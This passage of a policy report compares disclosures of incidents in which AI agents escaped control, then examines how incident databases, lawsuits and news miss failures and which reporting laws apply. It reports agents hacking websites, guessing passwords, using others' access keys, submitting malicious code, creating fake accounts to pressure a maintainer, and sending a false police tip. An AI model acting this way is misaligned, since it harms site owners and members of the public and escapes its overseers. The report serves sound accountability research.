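Four more cases involved OpenAI. One of its agents got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced this after a phone call with Sam Altman and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages. On 24 September the company said its agents had used the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Census Bureau in unexpected ways.

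The fourth case concerns a little-used German programming wiki. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits there, many of them tips for cheating on tests. The moderators began deleting pages in June. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, later traced the edits. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and the activity stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses linked to the company.

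Reuters published the story first. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI then confirmed the incident but did not say when it had learned of it. The company denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not answer the claim about executives.

In the last case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October and said no harm had resulted. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month.

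Some of these cases were not break-ins, since anyone can edit the German wiki and the information on the two US government websites was public. The comparison includes them because in each case agents used other people's systems in ways their developer had not intended. In the table, "delay" means the time from the event to the first public account.

| Case | Who noticed | Who published first | When the company confirmed | Delay |
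|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | 21 July | 3–5 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Probably Anthropic or a contractor | Anthropic | In the first account | Unknown |
| One company (Meta) | Probably Meta or Irregular | Meta, a week after Anthropic | In the first account | Unknown |
| Three companies (Google) | Probably Google or Irregular | *Wall Street Journal* | After the newspaper's inquiry | 2–5 months |
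| Australian Medicare statistics (OpenAI) | Probably OpenAI | Albanese | After his announcement | About 3 months |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | Nightingale | Probably Nightingale | Unclear | Unknown |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | The wiki's moderators | Reuters, early September | After Reuters's story | 2–3 months after the first deletions |
| SEC and Census Bureau websites (OpenAI) | OpenAI | OpenAI, 24 September | In the first account | Unknown |
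| UK government test (Anthropic's model) | Probably the UK AI Security Institute | The institute | October | Up to 4 months |

### Two ways to count the cases

The nine cases give different answers depending on which column we count.

| | Noticed the failure | Published it first |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and those testing their models | 6 | 4 |
| Organisations whose systems the agents entered or misused | 2 | 2 |
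| Outside researchers | 1 | 1 |
| Journalists | 0 | 2 |

Developers and testers found most of the nine failures, but outsiders told the public about most of them. Journalists found none of the failures but were the first to publish two.

The drop from six to four comes entirely from the Google and Medicare cases, and both codings are uncertain. Neither company has explained how it found out. If the victims noticed first, there is no drop. Google could also argue that it disclosed the hacks itself, but the table credits the newspaper because Google spoke only after a reporter asked.

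Some other codings could also change. OpenAI's staff may have spotted the activity on the German wiki before the moderators did. The people who run RubyGems may have noticed the attack before Nightingale did, although two people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned from Nightingale that their own agents were responsible. The UK institute may have announced its incident before October, which would shorten the delay.

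The row on US government websites favors OpenAI the most. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the research laboratory Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Two weeks earlier, Nolan (2026) had reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff had found agents using other people's access keys to collect data from an FBI crime-statistics site. Separate rows for these two findings would give outside researchers three cases in each column.

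The first count also makes the developers' monitoring look better than it was, because it includes failures they noticed too late to stop. OpenAI, for example, discovered its agents' use of the SEC and Census websites only when it reviewed their past behaviour.

### How one disclosure led to another

Hugging Face's notice helped OpenAI recognise its own attack. OpenAI then searched the records of millions of past training and test runs for similar behaviour, which it could have done earlier. Meta announced the same problem a week after Anthropic did. This order suggests, but does not prove, that some disclosures prompted others, because Irregular may have told its customers directly.

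Outside researchers also began investigating once they knew what to look for. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) cites six independent investigations that found OpenAI's agents using more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication, though this did not amount to hacking. The sites in Nolan's article include a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher and a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, where the agents left their queries and one user's access key for anyone to read.

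The researchers could find these cases because the agents had left traces on public pages. They probably could not have found the Google case this way, since Gemini got into one company by guessing passwords, and any record of that would normally be in private logs. For that case to become public, a reporter had to ask the company, and somebody most likely had to tip off the reporter.

OpenAI acknowledged some of the incidents only after outsiders had published them. In the RubyGems case, its staff apparently didn't know about the incident until Nightingale told them. OpenAI's failure to disclose the German wiki incident earlier is harder to excuse. If the employees who spoke to Reuters are right, people at OpenAI knew about it when the company published its long report on Hugging Face in August. OpenAI said in its defence that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that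 the industry has no standard for what to disclose. The industry did lack a standard, but OpenAI could have told the public about thousands of unauthorised edits to somebody else's website without one.

### How quickly did the companies speak?

The companies disclosed a great deal without being forced to. No US law required OpenAI to publish these incidents. The company admitted the Hugging Face attack a day after it found evidence of its own involvement, and gave outside researchers transcripts that made it look bad. Anthropic and Meta announced break-ins that, as far as anyone knows, no victim or journalist had made public.

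OpenAI also responded to what it found by pausing the training of its most advanced models the day after its announcement about the US government websites. The pause lasted from 25 September to 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

Openness can also hurt a company. OpenAI gave METR access, and the complaint uses figures from METR's published report to describe the message board and the size of the attack. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to keep outsiders away.

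But the dates support the claim of quick disclosure best in the Hugging Face case, where the victim had already gone public. In the Google, Medicare and German wiki cases, the public waited about two months or longer after the event, and the company did not speak first without prompting. A fair measure of the delay would start on the day the companies learned of each incident, not the day it happened, but no such date is public for these three cases. OpenAI could show how quickly it usually discloses incidents by listing the 80 or more it acknowledged to California, with the dates when each one happened, when staff noticed it, and when the company told the people affected.

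## Which failures do lawsuits, leaks and news reports miss?

California could compare OpenAI's public disclosures with a fuller count, but no such count exists for most kinds of AI failure. We can still work out which kinds are likely to be missing from the public record, and sometimes roughly how many failures are missing.

### Six filters

A failure has to get through several stages before it appears in a public database. Mengesha and colleagues list six:

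- Detection: the harm happens, and somebody is able to notice it.
- Attribution: somebody recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
- Recording: somebody makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: a database picks up the report.
- Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The losses multiply, so a kind of failure that is somewhat less likely to get through each stage can almost disappear from the database. In an invented example, two kinds of failure each happen 1,000 times in a year: a chatbot gives advice that immediately injures the user, and an algorithm wrongly denies someone a benefit. All of these failures fit the database's definition, so only five filters could exclude them.

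| Filter | Chatbot injuries: share that passes | Number left | Wrongful denials: share that passes | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 900 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Attribution | 0.8 | 720 | 0.4 | 120 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 648 | 0.6 | 72 |
| Disclosure | 0.7 | 454 | 0.3 | 22 |
| Capture | 0.9 | 408 | 0.5 | 11 |

Most people who lose a benefit cannot tell whether the decision was correct. Those who can tell it was wrong may blame a caseworker, because nobody has told them about the algorithm. Their complaints stay in the agency's files, where few reporters will see them.

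Chatbot injuries and wrongful denials are equally common, but counting database entries would make chatbot injuries look 38 times as common. This gap accumulates over several filters. Detection contributes the most, yet chatbot injuries are only three times as likely as wrongful denials to pass it.

If a new law made the agency disclose every wrongful denial in its files, the database would contain 36 cases instead of 11. It would still leave out the other 928 denials, which nobody had noticed, linked to the algorithm or written down.

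Nobody has measured how likely real failures are to enter the record, but Mengesha and colleagues give a rough ranking. A fatal driverless-car crash and a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media are both very likely to be recorded. Biased decisions that somebody challenges in court rank lower. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes ranks last. None of those people can afford to sue, no journalist covers the case, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

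### Which harms reach court

A lawsuit needs a victim who knows about the harm, a law that the defendant may have broken, damages large enough to pay a lawyer, and a defendant with money. US lawyers who represent injured people commonly take about a third of what they win. A third of a wrongly denied $3,000 benefit is $1,000, which would barely pay an expert to examine an algorithm for a day. Victims can sometimes combine small claims in a class action, but somebody first has to discover that they share a problem. A teenager who uses an app to make fake nude images of a classmate usually has too little money to be worth suing.

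Many of the cases that are filed then settle before trial. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains Priest and Klein's model and reviews how well it has held up.

A trial is expensive, so two sides that expect the same result have good reason to settle. They go to trial only if they disagree enough about who will win:

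(plaintiff's estimate of winning − defendant's estimate of the plaintiff winning) × damages > extra cost of a trial

Priest and Klein imagined all disputes on a line, running from very careful defendants to very careless ones, with the legal standard at some point along it. Each side estimates, with some error, where its case lies. Suppose the plaintiff places a case exactly on the legal standard, and the defendant places it one standard deviation (a typical error) towards the careful end. The plaintiff then puts its chance of winning at 50%, while the defendant puts it at 16%. With $10 million at stake, the plaintiff expects a trial to award $3.4 million more than the defendant expects. If a trial would cost the two sides a combined $1 million more than settling, they will go to trial.

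If both estimates move two standard deviations towards the careful end, the two sides disagree about the facts as much as before, but they put the plaintiff's chances at about 2% and 0.1%. That gap is worth only about $200,000, so they settle. The same happens when the plaintiff is almost certain to win. Trials therefore consist largely of close cases and tend to miss the clearest failures.

Tesla's trial over the Key Largo crash fits this pattern. Tesla had a reasonable hope of winning because the driver had admitted looking away from the road, and it turned down a $60 million settlement.

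Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials under certain conditions. Klerman and Lee report only modest support for this. One reason is that Priest and Klein thought 99% of US cases settled, when the true figure is about two thirds. Their more basic claim, that tried cases are unrepresentative, has held up well, though the direction of the bias varies. In one medical malpractice study, experts read the files of settled and tried claims. Only 10% of claims involving a real medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not involve one. The bias was in the opposite direction in private criminal prosecutions from the thirteenth century, and a study of New York injury cases found hardly any.

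Medical malpractice suits are probably the best guide to AI cases, because an AI company, like a doctor, usually knows more than the plaintiff about what went wrong. A well-informed defendant settles the cases it expects to lose. If AI companies do this, their trial record will make them look more careful than they are. The complaint stays public after a settlement, so settling hides the cause of the harm and what the company knew more than it hides the harm.

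Insurers could fill part of this gap, because they often pay the settlements and keep the files. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a shared incident database that would combine public reports with insurers' private data. The Closed Claims Project is a precedent from medicine. It pooled malpractice claims and, they say, helped sharply reduce deaths. But most insurance against AI failures currently comes from ordinary policies that were not written with AI in mind, so an insurer can pay for such a failure without recording that AI was involved.

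### What makes the news

Reporters look for events that are new, dramatic and easy to explain, preferably with a victim who will talk and a well-known company. The amount of coverage can therefore be a poor guide to danger. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) summarises research which found that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017, even as such accidents became rarer. Someone who judged the safety of flying by the news could have missed the improvement.

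Reporters may lose interest in a type of AI failure as it becomes common, so news coverage could understate how often it happens. The first lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots were international news, but few readers could name more than a handful of the 50 or more that OpenAI faced by September 2026. Attention is already very uneven. Richards and colleagues found that entries in the AI Incident Database had from one to 58 reports attached.

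The databases carry over these biases and add others. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. By Mengesha and colleagues' count, 123 named people had sent the AI Incident Database 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most contributors appear to submit articles they happen to read. The databases may therefore miss even a failure that made the front page in Jakarta.

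### Who leaks, and what companies volunteer

Most insiders who have spoken about AI failures seem to have worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta or Tesla, though this is an impression from well-known cases, not a measurement. There are good reasons to expect it. The leading AI laboratories employ many people who entered the field because they feared what AI could do. These people know each other, sign petitions together and can easily find a reporter who covers their employer.

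Leaks are less likely from a firm of six people that sells a fraud-detection model to local councils. Its employees may not think their work is dangerous, journalists are unlikely to call them, and their boss would quickly guess who had leaked. We should therefore expect to hear much more about frightening experiments at OpenAI than about bad decisions by obscure software, regardless of which does more harm.

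Voluntary disclosures are also skewed, towards failures that have no victim, and securities filings do little to correct this. Near misses outside the laboratory are especially likely to go unreported, because the person who was nearly hurt may never find out and has nothing to sue over.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles for each case and found that the person or organization that first exposed it was often not the famous whistleblower. At the energy company Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the whistleblower.

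| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |

When the economists gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%. Journalists evidently concentrate on the biggest cases. Employees' true share may be higher than 17%, because reporters may have had tips from employees that nobody disclosed.

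Lawyers exposed very few of the frauds in the sample, even though every one led to a lawsuit. They may do better with AI failures, because the family of someone who used a chatbot may have the whole conversation on a phone, whereas shareholders seldom have evidence of fraud until somebody else publishes it.

In the same study, 82% of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names said that they were fired, resigned under pressure or lost much of their responsibility for doing so. Financial rewards seem to make employees much more likely to come forward. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, and such cases are common in health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. The study found no evidence that the whistleblower protections Congress passed in 2002 had any effect.

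The number of leaks from an industry therefore depends on what insiders stand to gain and lose, as well as on how much goes wrong. An engineer who proves that an AI billing tool overcharged the government might become rich, but one who shows that a chatbot is harming teenagers can expect no comparable reward.

### Why counts are not rates

The number of failures in the public record is the product of three things:

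recorded failures = uses of the system × failures per use × share of failures that become known

A rise in recorded failures doesn't by itself show that a system has become more dangerous, because the count also depends on how much people use the system and how much attention the press gives it. If use triples and press attention doubles in a year, recorded failures could rise sixfold even though the system is as safe as before.

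Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans came to them with suicidal thoughts. The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles on the subject, one case was left for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then estimated the true numbers from OpenAI's published figures and the growth in chatbot use.

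| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Bad responses rose about 1.7-fold while relevant conversations tripled, so chatbots became safer per conversation. The rate of bad responses per conversation would matter more to someone choosing a chatbot, and the total number to someone planning crisis services.

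These estimates are rough. The researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and OpenAI had measured bad responses in deliberately difficult test conversations, so the 60% and 33% are probably too high for ordinary use. The researchers give only a 59% probability to the conclusion that harm per conversation fell while use grew. Even so, the estimates differ enormously from the database. Most of the four million conversations probably caused no injury that anyone could report, and if some did, hardly any made the news.

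### When silence is evidence

People sometimes defend a system by pointing out that nobody has reported a problem with it. This argument is stronger when problems are more likely to become public. In the invented example, each chatbot injury had about a 41% chance of reaching the database. If there had been ten injuries, the chance of none appearing would be 0.59^10, or about 0.5%, so an empty record would be good evidence that there had been fewer than ten.

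Each wrongful denial had only a 1.1% chance of appearing in the database, so even with 100 of them, the database would still be empty 34% of the time. An empty record should therefore reassure us much more about the chatbot than about the benefits algorithm. Both calculations assume that failures come to light independently. In practice, one reporter can uncover hundreds at once, and until that happens the record may show none.

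### The example of harm to children

The largest study of AI incidents involving children shows clear gaps in the record. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They gave each incident one label for the harm to the child, where the reports contained enough information.

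| Type of harm | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Sexualisation, such as fake nude images | 316 |
| Sexual exploitation | 131 |
| Addiction or compulsive use | 79 |
| Self-harm | 69 |
| Emotional distress | 36 |
| Desensitisation | 0 |

Desensitisation happens slowly and in private, and there is no particular day on which a newspaper could report it. A fake nude image that spreads through a school, by contrast, has a date, a victim, a culprit and often a police investigation. The last row therefore doesn't show that AI has never desensitised a child.

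Jiao and colleagues also warn that their ranking shows what surfaces in public reporting, and does not prove that sexualisation outweighs emotional dependence or subtle persuasion. The gap between reported and actual harm could be large. Mengesha and colleagues cite a spring 2025 survey in which 52% of US teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, which would be roughly ten million people. If 1% of them became dependent in a harmful way, there would be about 100,000 cases. The study, which covers many countries and years, includes only 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use.

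Despite their warning, the researchers cite these counts as the basis for several policy recommendations. They are right that sexual images of children need urgent action, whatever the ranking. But the counts are a poor guide to how much effort should go to slower harms. The study also contains no child's own account, since every incident came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or company. Asking children directly would be a better way to learn about dependence than waiting for incidents.

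### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two incomplete lists. They call this capture–recapture, because biologists use it to count animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later sees what share of a second catch has marks. The formula is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here *N* is the estimated total, *n₁* and *n₂* are the lengths of the two lists, and *m* is the number of cases on both.

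Suppose newspapers have reported 200 injuries from medical chatbots, hospitals have recorded 150, and 30 injuries are on both lists. The newspapers found 30 of the hospitals' 150 cases, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all cases, the total is 200 / 0.2 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 320 different injuries, so about 680 would be on neither.

This works only if being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. The main AI incident databases are far from meeting this condition. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources, and both are more likely to include stories that get a lot of coverage.

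For example, suppose there are 1,000 failures, of which 200 are famous and 800 are obscure, and each of two databases picks up 80% of the famous ones and 5% of the obscure ones. Each database then contains 200 failures, 160 famous and 40 obscure. About 130 failures will be in both databases, nearly all of them famous. The formula gives 200 × 200 / 130, or about 308, which is less than a third of the true number and barely above the 270 failures found in at least one database.

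Poor matching causes the opposite error. If two databases describe the same event differently and a researcher misses the match, *m* will be too small and the estimate too high. The existing totals don't help with matching, because *When AI Fails, What's Next?* treats each of its 9,705 entries from the three databases as a separate observation, so the same event can count up to three times.

A better estimate would combine sources that select cases differently, such as news reports, insurance claims, hospital records and complaints to regulators. With three or more sources, statisticians can also test for some kinds of dependence between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a similar method for deaths at sea. It estimates how many incidents and deaths several reporting systems all missed, based on which of those systems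 recorded each known incident.

Missing cases can also distort comparisons between groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examined ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The known cases gave annual rates of 0.57 per 100,000 for people sent to the Gulf and 0.38 for those who were not. Adding the estimated missing cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44. A larger share of cases was missing among the people sent to the Gulf, so the known cases had understated their extra risk. Comparisons between AI companies could go wrong in the same way if one company's failures are easier to discover than another's.

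Researchers are beginning to try the method on AI. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to AI agents with incomplete logs and sets out six conditions for using it, but all its data is synthetic. No version of the method can count failures that had no chance of appearing on any list, so adding more databases will not help count an algorithm's wrong decisions if nobody can tell they were wrong.

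### What the fall of Arthur Andersen revealed

Dyck and colleagues could study only the frauds that somebody had exposed. They later used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many had stayed hidden.

Andersen had audited Enron, whose fraud came to light in late 2001. Andersen's other clients all came under suspicion and had to find new auditors. Those auditors, along with regulators, investors and reporters, examined the companies' books much more closely than usual. In University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck says this scrutiny turned up three times as much fraud at former Andersen clients as at other companies.

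Suppose investigators found fraud at 3 in every 100 ordinary companies and at 9 in every 100 former Andersen clients. If fraud was equally common in both groups, at least 9 in every 100 ordinary companies were committing it, and investigators caught at most a third of them. The true share caught could be even lower, because the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients may also have missed some frauds.

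The weak point is the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. The economists compared the two groups in the years before the scandal and found no sign that Andersen's clients had committed more fraud. They also counted only frauds that began before the scrutiny did, since companies that know they are under suspicion may behave better. They estimated that between 29% and 52% of misconduct was caught, depending on the kind, with a best single estimate of 33%. They concluded that at least 10% of large US companies were involved in fraud.

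### Has AI had a similar experiment?

To repeat this for AI, researchers would need a sudden increase in scrutiny of some companies but not others, for reasons unrelated to how often their systems failed. They would also need enough companies to compare.

The attack on Hugging Face brought such a burst. If California's figures are right, the public knew of only 27 of the 80 or more cases in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, which is at most about a third. That share happens to be close to the estimate for fraud, but it is much weaker evidence. OpenAI came under scrutiny because its agents had attacked someone, so we cannot assume that other developers have failed as often. We also don't know how serious most of the undisclosed cases were.

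Irregular, the start-up that ran the tests behind Meta's and Google's break-ins, is a closer parallel to Andersen. Once such a problem comes to light, all of a contractor's customers have a reason to search their old records, even if their own models had never caused concern. Researchers could compare what these customers find with what other contractors' customers find. But Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a difference between three developers and four others could easily be due to chance.

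For AI systems that make many similar decisions, random checks would find errors better than waiting for a scandal. Sweden's welfare agency investigated a random sample of benefit claims, and a regulator could do the same with an insurer that uses algorithms. It could pick 1,000 denied claims at random, whether or not the patients had appealed, and have independent doctors review them. If the doctors judged 300 of the denials to be wrong, and their judgments were right, the share of all the insurer's denials that were wrong would probably be between 27% and 33%. UnitedHealth's critics say that only 0.2% of its patients appeal, so a review like this could find hundreds of errors that would never reach a court or newspaper. The regulator would need the legal power to demand the files.

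## What must AI developers report by law?

Today's reporting laws mostly rely on the company to decide whether an event meets a legal definition and, if it does, to tell an authority, rather than on a regulator to choose which files to check.

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters, 2026). Two states, the European Union and the US road-safety regulator have created reporting duties for AI. Older laws protecting investors and personal data cover some other failures. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

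| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State emergency office, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | A yearly summary without names | $1 million per violation, large companies only | January 2026 |
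| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Close to California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports by the office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | "Serious incident" | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority | No publication required | Set by each country | December 2027 or August 2028 |
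| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | No publication required | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| US vehicle crash order | Manufacturers and operators | Certain crashes with the system in use | 5 days, or monthly for minor crashes | Road-safety regulator | Most of each report | About $28,000 a day, up to $139 million | June 2021, loosened in June 2025 |
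| US securities rule | Listed companies | Cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The whole report | Varies | December 2023 |
| US data-breach laws | Companies holding personal data | Exposure of certain personal data | Varies by state | The people affected, sometimes regulators | Varies | Varies | In force in all 50 states |

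### California

The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI laws, covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gets into a model's weights without permission, changes them or copies them out, and death or injury results.
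2. A catastrophic risk (one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

The first three categories all require harm. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments limited the first and third to cases of "death or bodily injury". If a thief copies a model's weights but has not yet hurt anyone, the developer has nothing to report under the first category, even though the state could still act. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell under the fourth category.

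SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a roughly two-month delay. SB 53 did not cover the tip, because it hurt nobody, but if it had, Anthropic would probably have met the deadline despite the delay.

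The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. California does not request activity logs on its form, though Ezell and colleagues recommend them for finding a failure's cause.

Only the attorney general can seek a fine, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers must also report, but the law sets no fine if they don't. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold.

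The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. The emergency office or the attorney general may pass them to legislators, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news site, points out that even these copies may omit whatever the companies call trade secrets. Large developers must also send the emergency office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

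The first yearly summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's tracker, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no summary yet. The public therefore cannot tell how many reports, if any, companies filed in the law's first eleven months. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but nobody has said whether it reported any of those cases under SB 53.

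### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster finds in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically. A New York report must contain the same four pieces of information as a California report.

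The biggest difference between the New York and California laws is the deadline. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. A developer that has already reported an incident to New York has little reason to wait another 12 days to tell California, so New York's law may speed up reporting in both states.

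The new office can also write detailed rules, which could clarify the vague parts of the definition. As in California, the attorney general enforces the law. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, notes that private individuals cannot sue under it, so a victim could not take a company to court for failing to file a report.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for selecting job applicants, scoring credit and deciding on welfare benefits. The provider must report a serious incident, meaning that the system directly or indirectly led to one of the following:

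- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The clause on fundamental rights makes this much broader than the American laws. A welfare algorithm that illegally discriminates against women could qualify even if it injures nobody. An agency that builds such a system for itself counts as the provider, so it would have to report its own discrimination. Sweden's welfare agency rejected its supervisor's criticism for years, which suggests that an agency might readily decide it has nothing to report.

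Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, Article 73 will cover almost no AI systems.

The second duty, in Article 55, already applies. Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

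"Without undue delay" is vague, but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets specific deadlines. Companies that sign it promise to send a first report within two days of a disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death, and 15 days of other serious harm. The five-day deadline covers cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. Signatories also promise to analyse the root cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains these deadlines. Meta refused to sign. It still has to obey the Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does.

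### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The vehicle order is the oldest of the AI reporting duties and by far the most open. It comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Companies must report certain crashes if a driverless system, or a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot, was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

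NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days, rather than one, to report the most serious crashes. They must still report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag opens. But they no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance just because the car needed a tow. They need to report minor crashes of driverless cars only if there is at least $1,000 of property damage.

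Crash reporting to NHTSA is the only AI reporting duty with a substantial public record of what companies have filed. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months. It listed 392 crashes with driver-assistance systems, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 with driverless systems. The Tesla figure does not prove that Autopilot was more dangerous than rival systems, because many Teslas had it and they sent crash data to the company automatically, while another manufacturer might never hear about a crash.

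Regulators have also caught companies filing incomplete or late reports. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the road, and the company left the dragging out of its first reports. It later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In August 2025 the agency began examining why Tesla had filed some reports months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

The crash in Key Largo that killed Naibel Benavides Leon happened two years before the order existed. Tesla would have to report such a crash today, but the form has no field for how often the car had already detected that its driver wasn't paying attention. So the public would still have needed the lawsuit to learn about the 23 strikeouts.

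### Laws written for other purposes

The SEC's cybersecurity rule has the shortest fixed deadline for a public report, at four business days. The deadline runs from when the company decides that the incident is "material", meaning important to investors, not from when it happens. The rule covers threats to the company's own systems and data, so if a listed developer's agent broke into somebody else's network, the victim might have to report the attack but the developer might not. The rule also doesn't apply to OpenAI, whose shares are not listed.

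Before selling shares to the public, a company must also describe its main risks to investors in an S-1 filing. Anthropic admitted in its S-1 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. But a company can avoid this duty by staying private, and even one that files doesn't have to list every incident.

Data-breach laws cover a narrower set of failures. If an AI agent emails a customer's medical records to a stranger, the company may have to tell the customer and, in some states, a regulator. These laws do not apply if the agent gives the customer dangerous medical advice. A similar EU rule normally gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the authorities.

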